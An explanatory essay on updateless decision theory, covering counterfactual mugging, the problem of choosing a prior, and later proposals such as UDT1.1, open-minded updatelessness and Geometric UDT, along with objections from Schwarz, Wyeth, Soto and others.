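In counterfactual mugging, redefining what a choice controls doesn't help an agent that knows how the coin landed. Nesov's Omega asks for $100 on tails and gives $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid on tails, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss. Once the agent has seen tails, paying is worth −$100, and it should refuse under both causal and evidential decision theory. Nesov ruled out some easy ways around the problem by stipulating that the agent will never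 meet Omega again and that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches of a quantum multiverse.

Causal and evidential decision theory differ on when it is too late for an agent to promise to pay. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega predicts the agent by copying it at some moment. A causal agent would bind itself to pay before that moment, because its promise would affect the copy. After that moment it would not, even if the coin had not yet landed. An evidential agent would promise at any time until it learned that the coin had landed tails.

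But perhaps the agent doesn't know that it has seen tails. If Omega predicts by simulation, then on heads it must run a simulated agent that seems to see tails and hears the request for $100. The agent can't tell whether it is that simulation. If it gives the two possibilities equal probability and cares about the money its real counterpart receives, then even under causal decision theory paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss. With these stakes, paying is worthwhile whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation whose choice determines the prize is above 1/101.

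Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea extends. They start with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000. A causal agent normally takes both the box and the $1,000. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation, leaving the $1,000 has an expected gain of $499,500 over taking it. They then allow other parts of the world to depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough (differentiable, in their main results), they can construct self-locating beliefs under which causal theory permits every ex ante optimal policy.

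Causal theory may also permit bad policies. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who must choose twice without remembering the first choice. Dorothea can model each of the twin's choices as a noisy majority vote among three simulations of herself, which gives her a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Causal theory then accepts three policies: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. Judged by the prior, cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best policy available and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst. In some problems where the dependence has jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make causal theory accept the best plan.

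The simulation reply defends paying, but it also changes the problem somewhat, because the agent pays on the grounds that the coin may have landed heads and that its payment may cause a real reward. Omega might instead predict the agent's choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether they are simulated. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, including a prediction, but that is a substantial claim about what an agent is. An agent that rejects it would in that case know that the coin landed tails, as in Nesov's problem.

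### Caring about worlds that are not actual

The main objection to paying is that this agent has nothing to gain, because the $10,000 belongs to a course of events that did not happen and a rational agent need not care about worlds it knows are not actual. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes a closely related complaint about functional decision theory, a relative of UDT due to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In that theory, an agent asks what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, since people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who already faces the threat, and he calls the advice insane.

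He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, but he challenges the usual argument that updateless agents end up richer. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better. Refusing leaves people better off only if one also counts the blackmail they never encounter, and even then the result depends on the environment. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* made the same point with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. At Nesov's stakes, a disposition to pay is worth having only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about 0.33.

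Defenders of paying usually begin with precommitment. An agent that heard of the game in advance would sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it failed to hand over the $100, and nobody finds that contract irrational. They argue that the agent shouldn't need the contract in order to pay. Armstrong makes this a principle of his theory, in which an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. The agent could do this by leaving money with a third party, rewriting its own code, or simply making the effort to be consistent.

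Another commenter proposed a more everyday case. Two tickets remain in a lottery, one of them worth $10,000, and a man spends $100 on one for an absent friend. It loses, and he asks the friend for the $100. Several readers thought the friend should pay. Others answered that the friend has a relationship to protect, and that the case doesn't specify that the man would have kept the prize from a friend unwilling to cover a loss. Without those features, it is less obvious that people would still think the friend should pay.

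Schwarz can accept everything about the contract. He notes that decision theorists have long recognised that irrationality is sometimes beneficial, and wanting to be bound to an act doesn't make the act rational. He would rather design agents with different desires. A victim proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse blackmail on ordinary causal grounds. This works well for blackmail, because the proud victim gets something he wants by refusing. In counterfactual mugging, the agent would need a desire to honour bargains it never made, or to benefit a self that never existed. An agent with the second desire is hard to distinguish from an updateless one.

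The objection is harder to sustain in a symmetric version of the game. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to gain $9,900, while one that ignores the other side and so refuses is certain to get nothing. The objector therefore can't say that refusing is better in the actual world. Still, an agent might pay without caring about the other side if it takes its answer now as evidence of what it would have answered there. Asking for $200 on tails instead of $100 would weaken that evidence, because the agent would no longer face the same question on both sides.

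The appeal to reflective consistency is stronger than the appeal to contracts, because it concerns the agent's whole method of deciding. An agent that updates and expects to meet predictors like Omega can see that its method will cost it money, which gives the agent or its designer a good reason to choose a different method in advance. But this doesn't show that the agent should adopt UDT in full. A causal agent would rewrite itself to pay only those predictors that examine it after the change, because the rewriting can't affect a copy that Omega has already made. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that has never considered the matter, has just seen the coin land tails, and expects no more games of this kind. That agent can examine its method, see that it would gain nothing by changing it, and keep the $100.

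## Later versions of updateless decision theory and the problem of the prior

UDT1, Dai's August 2009 version, can fail to coordinate with a copy of itself. Suppose an experimenter copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. If they pick different letters, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. On input 1, UDT1 compares the consequences of returning A and of returning B, but assuming either one doesn't determine what it returns on input 2. If it reasons the same way about both inputs, the copies pick the same letter and get nothing.

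The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a version with a coin. An experimenter shows the agent how the coin landed and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent assigns probability r to choosing $20 in that other case, whatever it chooses in this one. Then the expected value of choosing $20 is 20r dollars and that of choosing $10 is 10(1 − r) dollars, so the agent chooses $10 if r is below 1/3. An agent this confident that it would choose $10 will do so however the coin lands, which makes its expectation correct.

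UDT1.1, which Dai proposed in February 2010, sets the observation aside and first compares whole policies under the prior:

π* = the π that maximises E[U | the agent follows π]

It then uses its observation o for the first time, to look up the action π*(o). The numbered copies have four policies to compare. "A on 1, B on 2" and its reverse each earn $20 in total, and the other two earn nothing. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and pick different letters.

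One reader objected that UDT1 could also win this game if the subroutine that Dai called its "mathematical intuition" happened to favour A on input 1 and B on input 2. Another reader called this cheating, because it builds the solution into the subroutine. The example shows that UDT1 can't guarantee coordination, but not that it must fail.

The guarantee requires comparing an enormous number of policies. With only 20 bits of input, there are 1,048,576 possible observations, and two possible actions for each give 2^1,048,576 policies. UDT1.1 defines the best policy but gives no practical way to find it. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Diffractor looked for environments in which the effect of one choice hardly depends on the others, so that an agent could go back to choosing actions separately.

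Functional decision theory (FDT) seems to share the flaw. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a LessWrong post of June 2025, considers players whose different decisions both depend on a common computation. An FDT agent imagines changing its own decision directly, which cuts that decision's link to the common computation and leaves the other player's decision unchanged. The post proposes choosing the policy upstream of both decisions, as UDT1.1 does.

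### Learning from a fixed prior

An agent with fixed weights on possible worlds can still respond to evidence, as Dai's urn example showed. In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) imagines designers who give equal odds to two theories of what humans value, puppies and rainbows. Their AI can find out which is right within three seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The expected utility is 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. It is 95 for finding out first and then making whichever humans value, so the updateless AI behaves exactly as if it had updated on the answer.

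The result changes if people care about what happens in worlds other than their own. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". Suppose people who value rainbows want them just as much in the world where humans value puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if the rainbow theory is true, so its expected utility is 100. Finding out first still yields 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after overwhelming evidence that humans value puppies.

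An updating agent can often recover from a poor prior, because evidence reduces the weight of worlds the prior overweighted. An updateless agent uses evidence only to select which part of its policy to carry out. If a world starts with a weight of 0.001, it keeps that weight whatever the agent observes, and a large enough payoff in that world can determine what the agent does in others. So it matters a great deal where the prior comes from and what it means.

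In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009), Dai considered four answers to the title question. The first is that only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. The second is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one the agent is in. The third is that some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is. The fourth is that all possible worlds are real, and probabilities measure how much the agent cares about each one.

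Dai's difficulty with all four answers was that the choice of prior seemed arbitrary. A prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular prior contains information. One popular candidate treats the world as the output of a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the agent has no basis for choosing one. Evolution may have given people sensible priors, but that leaves the question of what prior evolution started from. Dai leaned towards the fourth answer because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values.

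On this interpretation, someone who still cares about the world where the coin landed heads has good reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, and someone who cares only about the world they observe has equally good reason to refuse.

A commenter asked why people shouldn't then adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people can't choose what they care about that way. He asked whether the commenter, if convinced that all possible worlds were real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. Someone who would refuse already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. Dai's reply seems to describe most people correctly, but it doesn't help a designer who has to choose a prior for an agent that doesn't have one yet.

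David Matolcsi, building partly on Dai's work, shows in *Probabilities are not the right concept* how values can enter even a simple probability. Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once on heads and twice on tails, may choose at each awakening between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate with an independent chance p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, 1/2 = 3p/2 and the answer is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she compares the chances of getting at least one:

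1/2 = p/2 + [1 − (1 − p)²]/2

This gives p ≈ 0.382. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for rain or inflation, but prefers to ask which bet or action is at stake in puzzles about copies and simulations.

Dai has not settled on the caring interpretation. In a 2023 exchange, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that the prior is subjective and that no prior does best in every universe. Dai said that such an answer would be "pretty unsatisfying", and in 2024 he said that what a prior should contain is an open question in philosophy.

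### A coin made of mathematics

The prior also has to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives even and odd a probability of 1/2 each, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $450. If the agent computes the digit, finds that it is even and includes this in its prior, the policy's expected value is −$100.

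With an ordinary coin, the agent pays for the sake of a world that might have existed, but here the other world is a contradiction. This also makes Omega's task unclear. Suppose the digit is odd and Omega must work out what the agent would have done had it been even. In ordinary logic, a false premise implies everything, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true. One suggestion on LessWrong was that Omega use whichever statement has a much shorter proof. A critic replied that there might be a short proof that the digit is odd, which would give both statements proofs of about the same length.

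An agent that computes too little before it fixes its policy can't tell which policies are good, but one that computes the digit and builds the answer into its prior gives up the $450 bargain. The agent can still calculate, because a policy can include calculations. Suppose one envelope contains $100 and another leads to a loss of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. Opening one at random has an expected value of −$4,950. The best policy is to do the calculation if there is time and otherwise leave both envelopes alone, and an updateless agent can follow it.

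In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (March 2025), Cole Wyeth objects that an updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Wyeth asked updateless theorists how far back an agent should place its imagined commitments and got no agreed answer. The strongest view puts them before the agent's creation, since other agents may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point, the agent would know nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish. Wyeth rejects this design, writing, "I just would not build a robot that way."

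Wyeth proposes instead that the agent use evidential decision theory, with everything it knows now, to choose its future policy. Such an agent would still commit to paying predictors it expects to meet, but not one it first hears of after losing the toss. Wyeth admits that the problem returns if the agent can rewrite itself at birth, when it knows almost nothing. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes an intermediate course, in which a person first solves the philosophical problems and then, if updatelessness turns out to be correct, adopts it with the prior they have today rather than their later one.

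### Commitment against learning

By September 2023, Dai no longer regarded UDT as a clear advance. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed seven problems that he had hoped to solve, and wrote that he was unsure whether the theory was "even on the right track". For example, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do. People also seem to care about themselves in particular, rather than about everyone who fits a description, and UDT has no way to represent this. UDT treats disputes about self-locating probability as differences of preference, and Dai wanted to know where those preferences come from.

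Another item on the list is a reason to doubt that successful agents would want to become updateless. The example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Two updateless agents and one causal agent each meet one of the other two at random, without knowing which. If the updateless agents both cooperate, each gets 1.5 on average, and if they both defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects and gets 5, but if it became updateless like the others, it would cooperate and get 3.

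A commenter answered that anyone benefits from seeming trustworthy while cheating, so the problem isn't specific to UDT. Kosoy compared it with the game of chicken, where any sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock, so the rock "wins". Dai replied that a rock has no decision theory, whereas the causal agent has one and sees no reason to change it. His example undermines the argument that every agent, on reflection, would choose to be updateless, but it doesn't show that causal decision theory is better in general, since three causal agents would get only 1 each.

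In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto argues that updateless agents face an unavoidable trade-off between commitment and learning. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who plans to watch the opponent and swerve if necessary gives the opponent a reason to drive straight. A driver who commits early to going straight may make the opponent swerve, but if both commit, they crash. Even thinking about the opponent can put a driver at a disadvantage, because a driver who concludes that the opponent will go straight has a reason to swerve. So each driver may want to commit after as little thought as possible.

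Soto argues that an agent cannot safely gather all the information and then decide which parts to use, because that decision would itself depend on the information, so an opponent could exploit it. After critics objected to the picture of an agent that is scared to learn, Soto clarified that an updateless agent can learn what it likes, but uses its prior to judge whether its later actions should depend on what it learns. The trade-off remains, but Soto has no proof that it is severe in every environment, and someone who knows which facts are safe to act on can avoid much of it. One compromise, based on an earlier idea of Demski's, lets a small part of the agent set policy for the rest. This part also learns, but slowly, so the agent keeps its commitments for a long time but not forever.

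### Open-minded updatelessness

In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who writes as SMK proposed that an agent should be updateless about ordinary evidence but "open-minded" about its prior. Such an agent may revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed or reflects on what makes a prior reasonable. Demski defended a version of the idea in August 2024.

Demski first imagines that Omega comes back every week about the same coin flip. The coin landed tails, and Omega will ask for $100 every week forever. If it had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If the first payment is worthwhile under the prior, so is every later one. Demski expected many people to lose patience by the hundredth week, but several readers were happy to keep paying.

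The second example is stronger. Suppose the prior includes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy on Earth is to update and refuse to pay Omega. An updateless agent counts this reward even when it can see that it is on Earth. If paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 on Earth before updating, and Lizard World has a prior probability of 0.001, a reward above about $4.95 million is enough to make the agent refuse. A broad prior contains many such worlds, so an updateless agent could spend its life trying to earn rewards in worlds that don't exist.

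Dai objected that updating agents have a similar problem, since one might give up apples because it believes a god will reward it for doing so after death. Demski answered that updating agents have more ways to deal with such beliefs. Another reader noted that lizards who reward an action might cancel out lizards who punish it. Demski conceded that the original claim was too strong, but doubted that everything would cancel. So the example shows that UDT needs a well-chosen prior, but not how often an ordinary broad prior would mislead it.

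Demski defines a condition called "eventual learning" to express what is missing. Let P_n be the prior updated on everything the agent has observed up to time n. At time t, the agent chooses its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit. Suppose the agent always uses the beliefs it held a year ago. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its year-old beliefs don't include the result. If Omega keeps using the same coin, the agent pays for a year and then stops. It also learns, a year late, that it isn't in Lizard World.

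This agent is dynamically inconsistent. Before the toss it would like to bind itself to pay forever, so it has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski doesn't present eventual learning as a requirement of rationality. He also leaves open whether some rich prior would let ordinary UDT achieve eventual learning.

The main argument for open-mindedness concerns people who don't know their own prior. Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed their prior down to P₁ or P₂ but can't tell which is theirs, and the AI could find out. If the AI averaged the two and never updated, the result might be catastrophic by the designers' standards. They would want it to find out which prior is theirs and act on that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position regarding the prior they ought to endorse. Soto objects that nothing makes this kind of update safe, because a predictor could punish an agent for revising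 its prior just as easily as for looking at a coin. Demski was willing to assume that such cases are rare in the agent's environment, though the theory doesn't establish this.

Demski also questioned whether UDT would avoid rewriting itself. In 2024 nobody had a "tiling" theorem for UDT, which would show that an agent using it keeps its way of deciding as it changes itself or builds successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Such results need assumptions about which choices are correlated. One critic pointed out that a human who programs an AI probably decides in much the same way as other humans, while the AI's decision a thousand years later may resemble those of other advanced AIs. The human might then have reason not to leave the later decision to UDT.

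### Bargaining between hypotheses

Open-minded UDT lacked a definite procedure, and *Geometric UDT* supplies one. It divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent acts as an updating agent would. Otherwise it uses John Nash's solution to bargaining problems and picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this default.

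With nosy values, the default is to make whatever humans turn out to value, which scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. More rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no change raises both scores, and the AI keeps to the default. If each thing were twice as easy to make in the world where humans value the other, the AI would instead make rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, raising the scores to 200 and 180. An agent that only updated would still keep to the default.

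The chosen policy is also optimal under some prior, but not necessarily the agent's own. In the original nosy case, raising the weight of the puppy hypothesis from 0.5 to 10/19, or about 0.53, makes the default as good as always making rainbows. Demski distinguishes this "fair" prior from the "honest" prior, which expresses the agent's actual uncertainty.

A commenter thought the AI should just make rainbows, since neither hypothesis favors one world over the other and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that people who are unsure of their true values would want the AI to satisfy those values, and that Geometric UDT satisfies them better whatever they are. This is true only in comparison with the updating default, and in this example Geometric UDT does no better than that default. Ordinary UDT achieves 200 under the rainbow hypothesis, instead of 100. Geometric UDT keeps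 hypotheses from being ignored, but it has lower expected utility under the honest prior.

The procedure also has a technical weakness. If two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, no policy can do better under both, so the product of gains can never be positive. The agent then has no reason to choose a policy that does better under all the other hypotheses. Demski suggests leaving some hypotheses out of the bargain, which requires a way to decide which ones to include.

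Whether an agent pays in counterfactual mugging depends on how the possibilities are divided into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses and the default is to refuse, the tails side can only lose by paying, so the agent keeps its money. If both sides of the coin belong to one hypothesis, it pays. The choice of default also matters. In a rough calculation from 2024, Demski gave an agent $500 and five visits from Omega, and set the value of disagreement at zero. Paying k times leaves 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. The product of the two is highest at k = 2, so the agent pays twice.

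In February 2026, Demski argued again for UDT, against the view that causal and evidential decision theory can be right about which action to take now while UDT is right about which policy to have. Demski replies that a decision problem should include an account of how the agent comes to face it. Suppose Omega fills a large transparent box with money only if it predicts that the agent would leave a small sum in another box even after seeing that the large one is empty. The agents who find the large box empty are the ones who would follow advice to take the small sum, even though that advice looks sensible to someone facing an empty box.

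Demski therefore judges a way of deciding by its average result in problems where the agent's beliefs match what actually happens to agents like it. For each such problem, some UDT policy does best, but finding it requires the right prior, which the problem doesn't supply. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers UDT's need for the right prior a real disadvantage, and it is the same gap that Dai identified in 2009. The argument also depends on the average being the right standard, which someone who cares only about the actual world can reject. Demski allows for such a person by including how Omega's coin landed among the things the agent is unsure whether to care about. Such an agent may refuse to pay without being inconsistent, though Demski has not yet worked out the details.
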